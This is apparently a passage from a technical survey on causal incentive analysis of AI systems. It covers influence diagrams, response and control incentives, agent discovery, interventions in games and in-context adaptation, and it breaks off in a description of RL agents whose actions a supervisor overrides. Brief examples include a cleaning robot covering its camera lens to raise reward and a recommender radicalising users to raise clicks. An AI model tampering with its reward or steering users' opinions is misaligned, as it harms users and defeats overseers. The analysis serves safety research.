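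Pearl's reading of the recommender's five-node diagram requires a lot of assumptions, because it involves a claim about each node under every combination of interventions on the others. Dawid argues that modellers should justify such assumptions for each application rather than adopt them by default. He also recommends drawing the regime nodes, because a graph without them looks the same whether its author intends only conditional independence or Pearl's full set of causal claims.

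In *On the Classification and Subsumption of Causal Models*, Pearl (2016) answered a reader who thought influence diagrams were enough for all causal questions. Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels (association, intervention and counterfactuals) and holds that answering a question at one level requires assumptions from that level or higher. He places influence diagrams at the level of intervention, together with causal networks, but says influence diagrams cannot handle counterfactuals, which require functions, or new actions. The user of an influence diagram must judge what follows from each action, whereas in a causal network any node can become an action, and the user can derive the consequences from the graph and data.

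### Structural functions

A structural causal model includes the functions that determine each variable from its parents and a noise term. Pearl's interventional reading specifies only how often each outcome would occur under an intervention, while these functions also determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if a variable had been set differently.

Suppose a device receives a message X, flips an internal fair coin E, and outputs Z, where each variable is 0 or 1. One version encrypts the message by outputting X when the coin is 0 and the opposite of X when the coin is 1, so that Z = X xor E. A broken version ignores the message and outputs the coin, so that Z = E. In both versions, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the message is and however it was chosen, so someone who cannot see the coin cannot tell the devices apart. But if the message had been different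 on a particular occasion, with the same coin flip, only the encrypting device would have given a different output.

Heckerman and Shachter describe this kind of difference with a mapping variable, which lists all the ways in which one variable could depend on another. There are four ways for Z to depend on X:

| How Z depends on X | Z if X = 0 | Z if X = 1 | Encrypting device | Broken device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
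| Copies the message | 0 | 1 | half the time | never |
| Reverses the message | 1 | 0 | half the time | never |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | never | half the time |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | never | half the time |

An experiment can measure how often Z is 1 when X is 0 and how often Z is 1 when X is 1. These two rates cannot determine the four proportions, because even though the proportions must add up to one, three of them are still unknown.

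Dawid makes the same point about blame. If the message and the output were both 1, how likely is it that the output would have been 0 had the message been 0? The probability is 1 for the encrypting device and 0 for the broken one, and it could be anything in between for a device that sometimes encrypts and sometimes ignores the message. All these devices would produce the same experimental results. Dawid notes that in less symmetrical cases, data can narrow the probability to an interval, but rarely to a single value.

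Richardson and Robins object that the assumption of independent random terms is untestable and lets people calculate quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could estimate. The models of Everitt and colleagues also rely on this assumption. The objection is weaker for an engineered system than for a person, because engineers can sometimes record what would otherwise be an unmodelled random term. If they log the coin, it becomes an ordinary variable, and changing the message while the coin is fixed at 0 will show which device they have.

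### What each incentive requires

Value of information requires the fewest assumptions about what the arrows mean. Everitt and colleagues note that their results on it do not need a causal diagram. In the heating controller example, if we reverse the arrow between the morning temperature and the thermometer but keep the same joint probabilities, each variable's value of information stays the same, because it depends only on how well the variable predicts the consequences of heating.

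The same reversal gives the wrong answer for a response incentive. In the correct diagram, a directed path runs from the morning temperature through the thermometer to the heating decision, and every optimal policy responds to a change in the morning temperature. The reversed diagram has no such path, so the criterion rules out the response incentive. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams to argue that the weaker causal condition from the 1990s isn't enough. Both diagrams satisfy that condition and give the same joint distribution under any policy.

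The instrumental control incentive also depends on causal arrows between variables other than the decision. The morning temperature and the heating fully determine the evening temperature, so we could replace the arrow from evening temperature to comfort with arrows to comfort from the morning temperature and the heating. With suitable functions, every policy would yield the same probabilities as before. But the evening temperature would no longer lie on a path to comfort, so by the criterion there would be no incentive to control it. The altered diagram wrongly implies that lowering the evening temperature by opening a window wouldn't reduce comfort.

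Causal arrows alone don't always determine whether a system has an incentive. Suppose a system observes the output Z of the device above and chooses D, which is 0 or 1. Its utility U is 1 if D equals Z and 0 otherwise. The arrows are X → Z, Z → D (an information link), Z → U and D → U. With either device, the only optimal policy is to copy Z. If the device encrypts, changing the message X changes the output and therefore the decision, so there is a response incentive on X. There is none if the device is broken, because the message then has no effect on the output.

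Under any given policy, the two systems agree on every observational distribution and on every distribution that results from setting X, Z or D. An experiment confined to the diagram's four variables therefore can't establish whether the response incentive exists. Howard's canonical form, which Heckerman and Shachter developed further, adds functions to an influence diagram, but only for variables downstream of a decision. Everitt and colleagues point out that this isn't enough for response incentives, because the message is upstream of the decision.

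This matters for fairness audits. Everitt and colleagues prove that a system has a response incentive on a sensitive attribute, such as race, exactly when all its optimal policies are counterfactually unfair. A policy is counterfactually unfair if changing a person's attribute, but not their other circumstances, would have changed the decision or its probability. In the encrypting case, let X be an applicant's attribute and D the decision. An auditor will find equal acceptance rates for both groups, even though every applicant would have received the opposite decision with the other attribute. It is debatable whether this wrongs anyone, since the decisions reveal nothing about the attribute. But an auditor who has only the acceptance rates cannot tell whether the system is counterfactually fair.

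Control incentives can also depend on functions. Suppose the system now chooses the message, a screen displays the device's output, and the utility is 1 if the screen matches the output and 0 otherwise. Every policy earns 1. To test for an incentive to control the screen, we let the screen show what the output would have been under the other message, while leaving the real output unchanged. With the encrypting device, the screen and the output no longer match and utility falls to 0, so there is an incentive. With the broken device, they still match, so there is no incentive, even though the two devices again have identical interventional distributions.

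### Possible and actual dependence

The two devices share a diagram only under one of the conventions for drawing arrows. Everitt and colleagues draw an arrow wherever a dependence is possible. In their models, the function for Z takes the message as an input, but its output need not depend on the message. The arrow X → Z therefore fits both devices, and readers can draw a definite conclusion only from a missing arrow.

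Other authors draw an arrow only where the dependence is actual. Heckerman and Shachter require a set of causes to be minimal, meaning that if any one were dropped, the rest would not account for how the variable responds. In what they call a causal network, every variable's parents must be its causes, so the encrypting device has an arrow from X to Z and the broken device does not. The two systems then have different graphs, and the example no longer shows that one graph can be compatible with two incentives.

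Authors can also disagree about what counts as an actual causal effect. Dawid defines a causal effect by comparing distributions. Setting the message never changes the distribution of either device's output, so by his definition the message has no effect on the output, just as the bet has no effect on winning. Heckerman and Shachter compare outcomes in the same state of the world, so by their definition both the message to the encrypting device and the bet are causes. Richardson and Robins note that a missing arrow can likewise mean either that no individual would be affected or only that the population's distribution would not change.

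The graphical criteria for response and control incentives are valid only if missing arrows have the individual-level meaning. Suppose a team runs an experiment on the encrypting device, finds that the message doesn't affect how often the output is 1, and deletes the arrow from X to Z. The graph then has no path from the message to the decision, so the criterion wrongly rules out a response incentive. If the team had traced the wiring and found no connection from the message to the output, they could safely have deleted the arrow.

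A reader of a published analysis should therefore check what justifies each missing arrow on which its conclusion depends. Everitt and colleagues say that the causal relationships often follow directly from how engineers design a system and its objective, and design is the better kind of justification. In the recommender's diagram, the critical missing arrow runs from influenced opinions to predicted clicks. The click predictor receives the user model and the post but not the user's later opinions, so while its formula stays fixed, no change in one user's later opinions can alter the prediction for that user. This is true of both the predictor that gave the polarising post 0.60 and the one that gave it 0.30. Both recommenders fit the 2021 diagram, even with structural functions for every node. The values 0.60 and 0.30 come from the function for predicted clicks, and the diagram has no variable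 for how the engineers arrived at that function.

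## Choosing the variables and deciding what counts as the agent

Every diagram leaves out most of the system it describes. The person drawing it decides how finely to divide the system into variables and which of them to call decisions. These choices can change the result of an incentive analysis even when every arrow is causal.

### Variables with more than one way to set them

Setting X to x should have the same result however someone does it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show how this can fail when one variable is a combination of others. In their hypothetical example, researchers conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. But total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Diets that lower the total can change LDL and HDL by different amounts, and so have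 different effects on heart disease.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

There are two ways to set total cholesterol to medium, one giving a 0.8 probability of heart disease and the other 0.1. In the example's population, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, so about 48% have heart disease. Setting everyone's total to medium could therefore raise or lower that rate, depending on how it is done.

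Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the ambiguity. If the trial used a drug that produced low HDL and high LDL, researchers would find a probability of 0.8 and couldn't tell from the data that another drug could have produced 0.1. Spirtes and Scheines think it would be more honest to report the whole range, to weight the possibilities by prior beliefs about the underlying variables, or to answer "can't tell".

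The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 0.3 probability of heart disease, so the intervention has a definite effect on heart disease. But it has no definite effect on another disease, whose probability depends only on HDL and is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. A variable can therefore be adequate for some questions about a diagram but not for others.

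Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, discuss body-mass index, which a person could lower by diet, gastric surgery or limb removal. They object to a strict rule against variables that can be changed in several ways. Someone who changes diet also walks down different supermarket aisles and uses different cookware, they argue, but nobody has to model this to conclude that an overweight person who loses weight on a high-protein diet will have a lower risk of heart disease. They propose instead an assumption they call precedent, which is roughly that people have already taken every action under consideration, in all the relevant circumstances, and that the data include the consequences. Precedent, together with a further technical assumption and an observed conditional independence, can justify treating an action as an intervention on a variable.

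Precedent is less plausible for a system that searches for new ways to raise a score. In another example from Johnston and colleagues, an author wants to know whether romance sells better than science fiction, and the data record each book's genre as the bookseller judges it. The author could write a romance, or an obvious science fiction novel designed so that the bookseller's algorithm classifies it as romance. Johnston and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a causal model to cover the second option, but in a safety analysis that option may be the one that matters. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward comes from a camera that checks the floor for dirt. The robot can raise its reward by cleaning the floor or by covering the lens, and a diagram with a single arrow from action to reward fits both. Separate nodes for the floor and the camera image would distinguish them.

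User opinions can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose that a node stands for the share of a platform's users who hold extreme opinions. At first, 30 of its 100 users are extreme. As in the earlier example, extreme users click on a polarising post with probability 0.8 and moderate users with probability 0.3. The platform can raise the extreme share to 60% by persuading 30 moderates or by driving 50 moderates away:

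| | Extreme users | Moderate users | Click rate | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 70 | 0.45 | 45 |
| 30 moderates become extreme | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 60 |
| 50 moderates leave | 30 | 20 | 0.60 | 30 |

Radicalising people and losing them have the same effect on the click rate, but the first raises the number of clicks and the second lowers it. If the system maximises the click rate, a diagram with this node may admit an incentive to control users' opinions. The diagram will not show which method the system would use, and a designer would need different safeguards for each.

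### Rules for choosing variables

Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, complains that existing causal frameworks give no guidance on the choice of variables. Kenton and colleagues offer some, based partly on earlier work:

- A variable should represent something that matters in the analysis, either because an agent could use it to influence other things or because it is valuable in itself.
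- It should be fully clear how to measure the variable and how to intervene on it. The same applies to its mechanism, meaning the way it depends on its parents.
- The variable's possible values should cover every outcome, and no two should be able to occur together. "Cold or mild" is a poor set of values for a room that is sometimes hot.
- Variables should be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another by definition. A graph that includes HDL, LDL and total cholesterol breaks this rule, because low HDL and low LDL together exclude a high total.

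Kenton and colleagues give the content a recommender selects and the preferences of a user as examples of good variables. But "the preferences of a user" doesn't yet meet their own requirement about measurement and intervention. A survey and a click record may indicate different preferences, and an experimenter could change the survey answer by persuading the person or by rewording the question. A more usable variable would be the user's answer to a fixed survey question one week after seeing the posts, which the experimenter may change only through the posts. The analyst would also have to say what it means to change how opinions respond to posts. In the constructed recommender example, it meant changing s, the probability that a polarising post makes a reader extreme.

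Utility nodes in particular can violate logical independence. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) imagine one agent who wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another who wants as few as possible. If each agent had a utility node, the value of one node would logically determine the value of the other, although neither causes the other. Jørgensen et al. therefore treat a utility as a function of the variables in the graph and don't give it a node.

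In the heating controller's diagram, it is similarly unclear whether the arrow from temperature to comfort is causal. If "comfort" is just a name for an evening in the right temperature range, nobody can change it without changing the temperature, so the arrow is not causal. If a device computes a comfort score, the arrow is causal, because somebody can alter the device without changing the temperature. The distinction matters for safety because a system might be able to tamper with such a device.

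Kenton and colleagues also advise modellers to keep object-level variables separate from mechanism variables, since drawing a policy as an ordinary node has caused confusion. They recommend paying particular attention to how coarsely the system is divided, which they say may affect whether the modeller finds an agent at all.

### An actor and its critic

Their example is the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The actor chooses an action (A), which affects the state of the world (S), which determines the reward (R). The critic predicts the reward each possible action would bring, and Q is the list of these predictions. Y is the prediction for the action the actor takes. The actor tries to maximize Y, while the critic tries to make Y match the actual reward, so the critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)².

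Suppose a delivery robot can take a path, for a reward of 1, or a shortcut across a flower bed, for a reward of 3 because it arrives early. A well-trained critic predicts 1 and 3, and the actor takes the shortcut. If the designers cut the shortcut's reward to 0 and retrain the system, the critic predicts 1 and 0, and the actor switches to the path. So the system as a whole adapts to the reward when it decides whether to cross the flower bed.

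Neither the actor nor the critic does this alone. The critic is scored only on accuracy, so it gets the highest possible score both before and after the change. The actor responds only to the critic's numbers, and if these stayed at 1 and 3, it would keep taking the shortcut whatever the real reward was.

An analyst could draw this system in at least three ways:

- **With the critic as the only agent.** The action is then a chance node. The only directed path from Q to W runs through Y, so the graph admits no instrumental control incentive on the state or the reward.
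- **With the actor and the critic as separate agents.** Kenton and colleagues consider this drawing correct. The criterion for a control incentive assumes a single agent, so they say it can't be applied, and that somebody would need to develop a concept that captures the influence the two exert jointly. Jørgensen and colleagues note that applying the criterion to each agent anyway suggests that neither has an incentive to manipulate the state.
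- **With the whole system as one agent.** This coarser drawing keeps only the action, the state and the reward, and the reward is the utility. The state lies on the directed path from action to reward, so the graph admits an incentive to control it.

Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the reliability of incentive analysis in a 2019 private communication because the critic-only drawing looks reasonable but gives the wrong answer. They say the system is trying, in an intuitive and practical sense, to influence both the state and the reward.

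The critic-only drawing has the same variables as the two-agent drawing, and its arrows can all be correct. But it wrongly labels the action a chance node, which treats the actor's behaviour as fixed. The actor adapts to the critic's predictions, which adapt to the rewards. That adaptation happens when the policies are chosen, outside the single episode that the diagram represents, so no arrow from Q to A shows it. The recommender's diagram left out the fitting of the click predictor in the same way.

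Kenton and colleagues assert without proof that the one-agent drawing is also accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues prove it using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple model faithfully summarises a detailed one. The analyst specifies which detailed variables correspond to each simple variable, and how to translate interventions. The simple model is a valid abstraction if intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the outcome gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention and making it in the simple model. They prove that the one-agent model is a valid abstraction of the actor-critic system they construct, and that the model's action responds optimally to the reward, though neither of the original agents has the reward as its utility.

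Trained systems may not behave like this idealised pair. Suppose the robot has never tried the shortcut, and the critic predicts a reward of 0 for it. The critic's prediction for the path is correct, and its score depends only on actions the actor takes, so being wrong about the shortcut doesn't lower its score. The actor is given predictions of 1 for the path and 0 for the shortcut, so it stays on the path. Each part is doing as well as it can given what the other does, yet the system misses a reward of 3. An analyst using the one-agent diagram would expect the robot to cross the flower bed. That diagram is still a better guide than the critic-only diagram to what the system has an incentive to do once it has explored enough.

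### Labels that depend on the other variables

The labels "decision" and "utility" can change when a modeller adds or removes variables, even if nobody makes a mistake. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a procedure that assigns labels by testing which variables adapt to changes in others. A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. The labels depend on which of these three variables the modeller includes:

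| Variables in the model | Labelled a decision | Labelled a utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If people measured temperature on a different scale, the designer would have drawn a different blueprint, so the blueprint counts as a decision when the model includes it. If the model leaves it out, the modeller sees only that the thermometer would have been different, so the thermometer counts as the decision instead. These labels don't contradict each other, because the first model describes how the thermometer depends on the blueprint, while the second describes which thermometers get built.

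In general, leaving out a utility causes the procedure to label its parents as utilities, and leaving out a decision causes it to label the decision's children as decisions. In the first recommender design, where the system maximises actual clicks, a modeller who omitted clicks could find influenced opinions labelled as a utility. The diagram would then suggest that the system values certain opinions for their own sake. Both diagrams correctly show that the system steers opinions, but only the one with clicks shows that it does so as a means to clicks. That diagram therefore suggests that the system would stop steering opinions if they no longer affected clicks.

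What counts as an agent also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A thermostat turns on a heater when a room is cold. If somebody changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so it isn't an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't. Kenton (2024), in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, accordingly describes the method as discovering the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The 2022 abstract doesn't include this qualification.

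Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a broader claim. They list four properties that a system needs in order to have agency and argue that each depends on a choice by the observer:

- **A boundary.** One can draw the boundary of a learning system around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers, and the choice can change which policy is optimal.
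- **Being the source of its own actions.** Here Abel and colleagues rely on the result that whether a causal model contains an agent depends on its variables.
- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°", and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. An observer needs a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.
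- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy changes its action when its input changes, which one observer might count as adaptation. Another might not, because the same input always produces the same action.

Abel and colleagues call these commitments a reference frame and describe the choice of frame as arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they acknowledge that they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof.

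The dependence seems real, but "arbitrary" is too strong for the cases above. Once the variables are fixed, Kenton and colleagues can use experiments to assign the labels, at least under their assumptions. The three thermometer models are compatible, and each accurately describes part of the same process. The critic-only diagram, however, treats the robot's choice of route as fixed, when retraining the robot with a different reward would change it. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose between frames by their predictive or explanatory power. By that standard, the critic-only diagram is worse than the other two drawings.

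Some papers place agents outside the causal model. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) takes the notion of an agent as a primitive and has agents assign the interventions. They needn't be human or intelligent, but nothing in the system can change their behaviour. By that convention, a recommender that responds to a user model isn't an agent if the user model is one of the variables. The word "agent" can therefore mean different things in two analyses, which is worth checking before comparing them.

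### When two agents look like one

The labelling procedure can also go wrong when the set of variables is correct. In an assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot tries to help a human whose preferences it can't see. The human knows those preferences and makes two decisions. The robot observes what the human does and makes two decisions of its own. The human and the robot have the same utility, which depends on all four decisions and on the human's preferences.

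Kenton and colleagues found that their procedure assigns all four decisions in the assistance game to a single agent, because it groups decisions with the utilities they serve and all four serve the same utility. They believe the experiments would correctly show which decisions adapt to what, so the error comes from the grouping. Their proof that the procedure works assumes that separate agents don't share a utility in this way, so it doesn't cover this game.

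This error would matter in a safety analysis. Designers use assistance games to study how a robot should act when it doesn't know what a person wants, but if the human and robot are treated as one agent, there is no one to misunderstand or mislead. As a possible fix, Kenton and colleagues suggest checking whether the decision rules within a supposed agent depend on one another in a circle. The human's best way of signalling a preference depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how the human signals. This circular dependence would be a reason to treat them as two agents.

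A shared utility is therefore not enough to make two decision-makers one agent, and the actor-critic system shows that it isn't necessary either. Jørgensen and colleagues propose instead to test how well a one-agent description predicts what a group does. They tried this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, whose votes set each country's level of pollution. After changing the citizens' preferences, they predicted the new levels by treating each country as one agent with its own preferences. They used the levels from before the change as a baseline.

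When each country adopted the median vote, the one-agent description cut the prediction error by 88.6%. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which charges voters for the costs they impose on others, it cut the error by 95.0%. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country, the description did 9.3% worse than the baseline. The same citizens therefore approximated a single agent well under two voting rules and poorly under the third. However, the test measures only prediction, so a human and a robot who cooperate perfectly might pass it as a single agent. Someone who wants to know whether the robot could mislead the human would still need to draw them separately.

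## Saying when an intervention happens and whether the system can adapt

Even when everyone agrees on the variables and the agents, the effect of changing a variable can depend on whether the system's policy is already fixed or the system can take the change into account when choosing it. The diagram is the same in both cases, so the analyst has to state which one applies.

### A mouse on the ice

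In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75. Otherwise, it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square with probability 0.1. The utility (U) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The diagram is D → X → U.

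A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. A mouse that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30, so the optimal policy is to go right. Now suppose somebody changes the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1:

| | The mouse chooses | Chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | right | 0.70 |
| After the change, with the old policy | right | 0.30 |
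| After the change, with a new policy | left | 0.70 |

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) calls an intervention pre-policy if agents know about it when they select their policies, and post-policy if they don't. The table's last row shows the effect of a pre-policy intervention, and the row above it shows the effect of a post-policy one.

Suppose the mouse runs repeated trials and can learn only from earlier ones. If the experimenter moves the cheese on every trial, the mouse can learn about the change, so the intervention is pre-policy. If the experimenter waits until the mouse has settled into a habit and then moves the cheese for a single trial, the intervention is post-policy.

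Despite the names, Hammond and colleagues say the difference is in what the agents know, not the order of events. An experimenter might move the cheese a year before the mouse arrives, but if the mouse learned its habit in another cage, it will still go right and get the cheese 30% of the time.

A mouse that can adapt won't always change its behaviour. Going right is best when the cheese is probably on the right and the mouse probably goes where it intends, and also when neither is true. If the experimenter moves the cheese and also makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way with probability 0.75, going right still yields 0.70. The experimenter would see the mouse choose right as before, and might wrongly conclude that it can't adapt.

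### When some agents know and others do not

With several agents, one agent's knowledge of a change can affect another's payoff. Hammond and colleagues use an example from economics in which a worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. The only input to a firm's automated hiring system is whether the worker went. A job is worth 5 to the worker, while going to university lowers a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from rejecting a hard-working one.

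In one equilibrium, meaning a set of policies where no agent gains by changing only its own, nobody goes to university and the firm hires only people without a degree. Suppose the government then sends every worker to university. If the hiring system's policy is already fixed, the firm rejects them all, and the worker's average payoff is −1.5, the cost of the degree. If the firm can respond, it will recognize that a degree is no longer evidence of temperament. Hiring gives the firm 0.5 on average and rejecting gives it −0.5, so it hires everyone, and the worker's average payoff is 3.5.

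The answer for the fixed hiring system also depends on the equilibrium. In another equilibrium, all workers go to university anyway and the firm hires graduates, so the government's intervention changes nothing and the worker gets 3.5. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer such questions with a set of values for all the equilibria.

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, point out that earlier work treated an intervention as visible either to every agent or to none. They let each agent see a different subset of the changes. For example, the worker may have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has new hiring quotas that it hasn't disclosed. They build all interventions from four primitive ones:

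- **Fixing an object-level variable**, which replaces the rule that gives an ordinary variable its value. Sending every worker to university is an example.
- **Fixing a mechanism variable**, which changes the probabilities or the policy behind an ordinary variable. An example is imposing a policy of rejecting every applicant, in a way that workers can take into account.
- **Adding an object-level variable**, such as an entrance test.
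- **Removing an object-level variable.**

Their first theorem states that this set of four primitives is sound and complete. Soundness means that each primitive is a valid intervention, which they define as a function from the probability distributions that rational agents could produce in the original game to those possible in the changed game. Completeness means that every such function is a combination of primitives. The proof of completeness adds all the variables of the new game, removes all those of the old one, and then attaches the new rules by which agents choose policies. A description built this way may have nothing to do with how an engineer would make the change.

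A second theorem states that for any assignment of visible changes to agents, one can order the primitives so that each agent chooses its policy when the game is exactly as that agent sees it. Some steps may undo earlier ones. To calculate the result, one finds an equilibrium, fixes the policies of the agents who will see no further changes, makes the next changes, and repeats. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation is intractable in general.

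They use it to study commitment, where one player fixes its policy before the game begins. In the table, the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader gets more from T than from B. The follower therefore expects T and plays L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to B, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3. If the leader makes the same commitment secretly, the follower still plays L and the leader gets only 1. (Mishra and colleagues give 2 for the secret commitment, which doesn't match their own payoffs.)

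Another of their examples is the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone cooperator loses 5 and a lone defector loses nothing. The designer removes the penalty for mutual cooperation but tells only Alice. From her point of view, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria. If she chooses between them by tossing a coin while Bob defects, their average joint loss rises from 4 to 4.5, even though the designer only removed a penalty. This result depends heavily on the coin toss. Cooperating still never gives Alice more than defecting, and she loses 3 more by cooperating if Bob defects, so a cautious Alice would defect.

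In this framework, an intervention is "visible" to an agent if the agent has an opportunity to adapt its policy in response. A trained system can receive information about an intervention without having this opportunity. For example, a deployed system's sensors may register a change, but if its policy is fixed, it cannot adapt. Training can also adapt a policy to a change even if nobody has described the change.

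### Frozen policies and the processes that produce them

Whether a system can adapt to an intervention depends on what counts as the system. Kenton and colleagues' thermostat, for example, carries on as before when somebody makes its heater cool the room. The heating controller described earlier switches its device on when the thermometer shows "cold", which yields an average comfort of 0.9. Suppose somebody replaces the heater with a cooler that leaves a cold room cold and makes a mild room cold. If the controller keeps its policy, the evening is comfortable only when the morning is mild and the thermometer is right, so comfort falls to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Designers who knew about the cooler would have programmed the controller never to switch it on, for a comfort of 0.5. The replacement is post-policy for the installed controller, but it would be pre-policy for a system that included designers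 who knew about it.

The controller responds to the weather, but it follows the same policy on cold and mild mornings. A change in its decision is therefore not evidence that its policy has changed.

The same goes for reinforcement learning, where the training process can adapt but the finished policy usually can't. Kenton and colleagues argue that a search for goal-directed behaviour often has to include the process that created the system, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

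The recommender with a predictor fitted to past clicks can adapt to a change in users only if the change affects the data used to fit the predictor. Suppose s, the probability that the polarising post makes a reader extreme, rises from 0.2 to 0.6 after the engineers fit the predictor. Without refitting, the predictor still gives the polarising post 0.40, so the system goes on showing the neutral post, which scores 0.5. If the engineers refit the predictor to new data on both posts, it will give the polarising post 0.60 and the system will switch to that post.

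But a recommender that has shown only neutral posts since the change has no new data on how people react to polarising ones. Refitting the predictor to the system's log will leave the estimate at 0.40, however often the engineers do it. If s instead falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the system is already showing everyone the polarising post, so its log will include the lower click rate and the predictor can adjust at the next refit. The same retraining schedule therefore lets the system adapt to one change but not the other.

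### Language models that adapt without retraining

Kenton and colleagues drew this contrast between training and finished policies in 2022. Agents built on language models often have frozen weights but don't behave as if their policy were frozen, because they can use a record of what has happened so far. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) expresses such a policy as

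π_θ(a | s, C)

where a is the action, s is the current state, θ is the network's weights and C is the context, a record of earlier states, actions and rewards. The weights stay fixed, and the system adapts only because the context changes.

A mouse of this kind might go through 20 trials in one context, all after the cheese has moved to the left. It goes right on the first five trials, with a 0.30 chance of cheese on each, then works out the change and goes left on the other 15, with a 0.70 chance on each. Its average chance is (5 × 0.30 + 15 × 0.70) / 20 = 0.60, compared with 0.30 for a mouse with a fixed policy and 0.70 for one that knew about the change from the start. If the experimenter then clears the context, the mouse goes right again.

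Whether moving the cheese was a pre-policy or a post-policy intervention depends on what we call the policy. If the policy is the rule that takes the current state and the whole record and returns a choice, it stayed fixed throughout and the intervention was post-policy. The mouse went left because it observed something new, so the diagram needs information links from earlier outcomes to later decisions. If the policy is the mouse's rule for a single trial, it changed after the fifth trial, and the intervention was pre-policy for the later trials. Either description can be correct, but an analyst who draws only one trial and assumes the policy is fixed because the weights are frozen will predict 0.30 for all 20 trials.

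Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, this mouse could count as an agent without its training process, because it changes its behaviour when the consequences of its actions change. They regard humans as clear cases of agents partly because it is easy to tell a person, in ordinary language, that an action's consequences have changed. One can often tell a language model in the same way.

It is less clear how far language models learn from consequences in this way. *TR-ICRL* (2026) describes it as a hypothesis that a network with fixed weights internally carries out a reinforcement learning procedure as it processes its context. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) examines models that receive a plain record of past attempts and their rewards. Its subtitle describes this as closer to in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from examples, than to reinforcement learning.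 The difference would show if the mouse's record contained ten trials on which it went right and seldom found cheese. A mouse that learns from rewards would try going left, whereas one that imitates its record would go right again. The imitating mouse's behaviour depends on its context, but it has not adapted to the consequences of its actions.

Adaptation can also outlast a single context. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) separates changes to an agent's context from changes to its weights. The context changes include updates to a memory, which might record that a user prefers simple wording, and to a library of skills, such as the steps for writing an abstract. Both are text, which the agent updates from records of what people do. An agent with such a memory could start a new session with a different policy from the one it had last week, even if its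 weights haven't changed.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) considers agents in lasting roles, such as a coding agent that works on one repository, and compares adaptation in context, in weights and in both. It argues for looking beyond context because the context window is limited and different experiences compete for space in it. For agents like these, a reading of the diagram has to state whether the weights, the saved memory and the current context stay fixed while the intervention takes effect, because "after deployment" alone doesn't establish whether the intervention is post-policy.

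### Training that ignores an override

A training process may also fail to adapt to something that was present from the start. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied systems whose chosen action may differ from the action executed, for instance because a supervisor overrides it. They model this situation as a modified-action Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which each action affects the next state and the reward. The modified version adds a rule that determines the executed action from the current state and the system's policy.

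They compared four algorithms:

- **Q-learning** estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the system will take the best available action at the next step.
- **Virtual Sarsa** assumes that the next action will be the one the current policy chooses.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the next action that actually took place, including any override.
- **Evolution strategies** try out variations of the whole policy and favour those that earn more reward.

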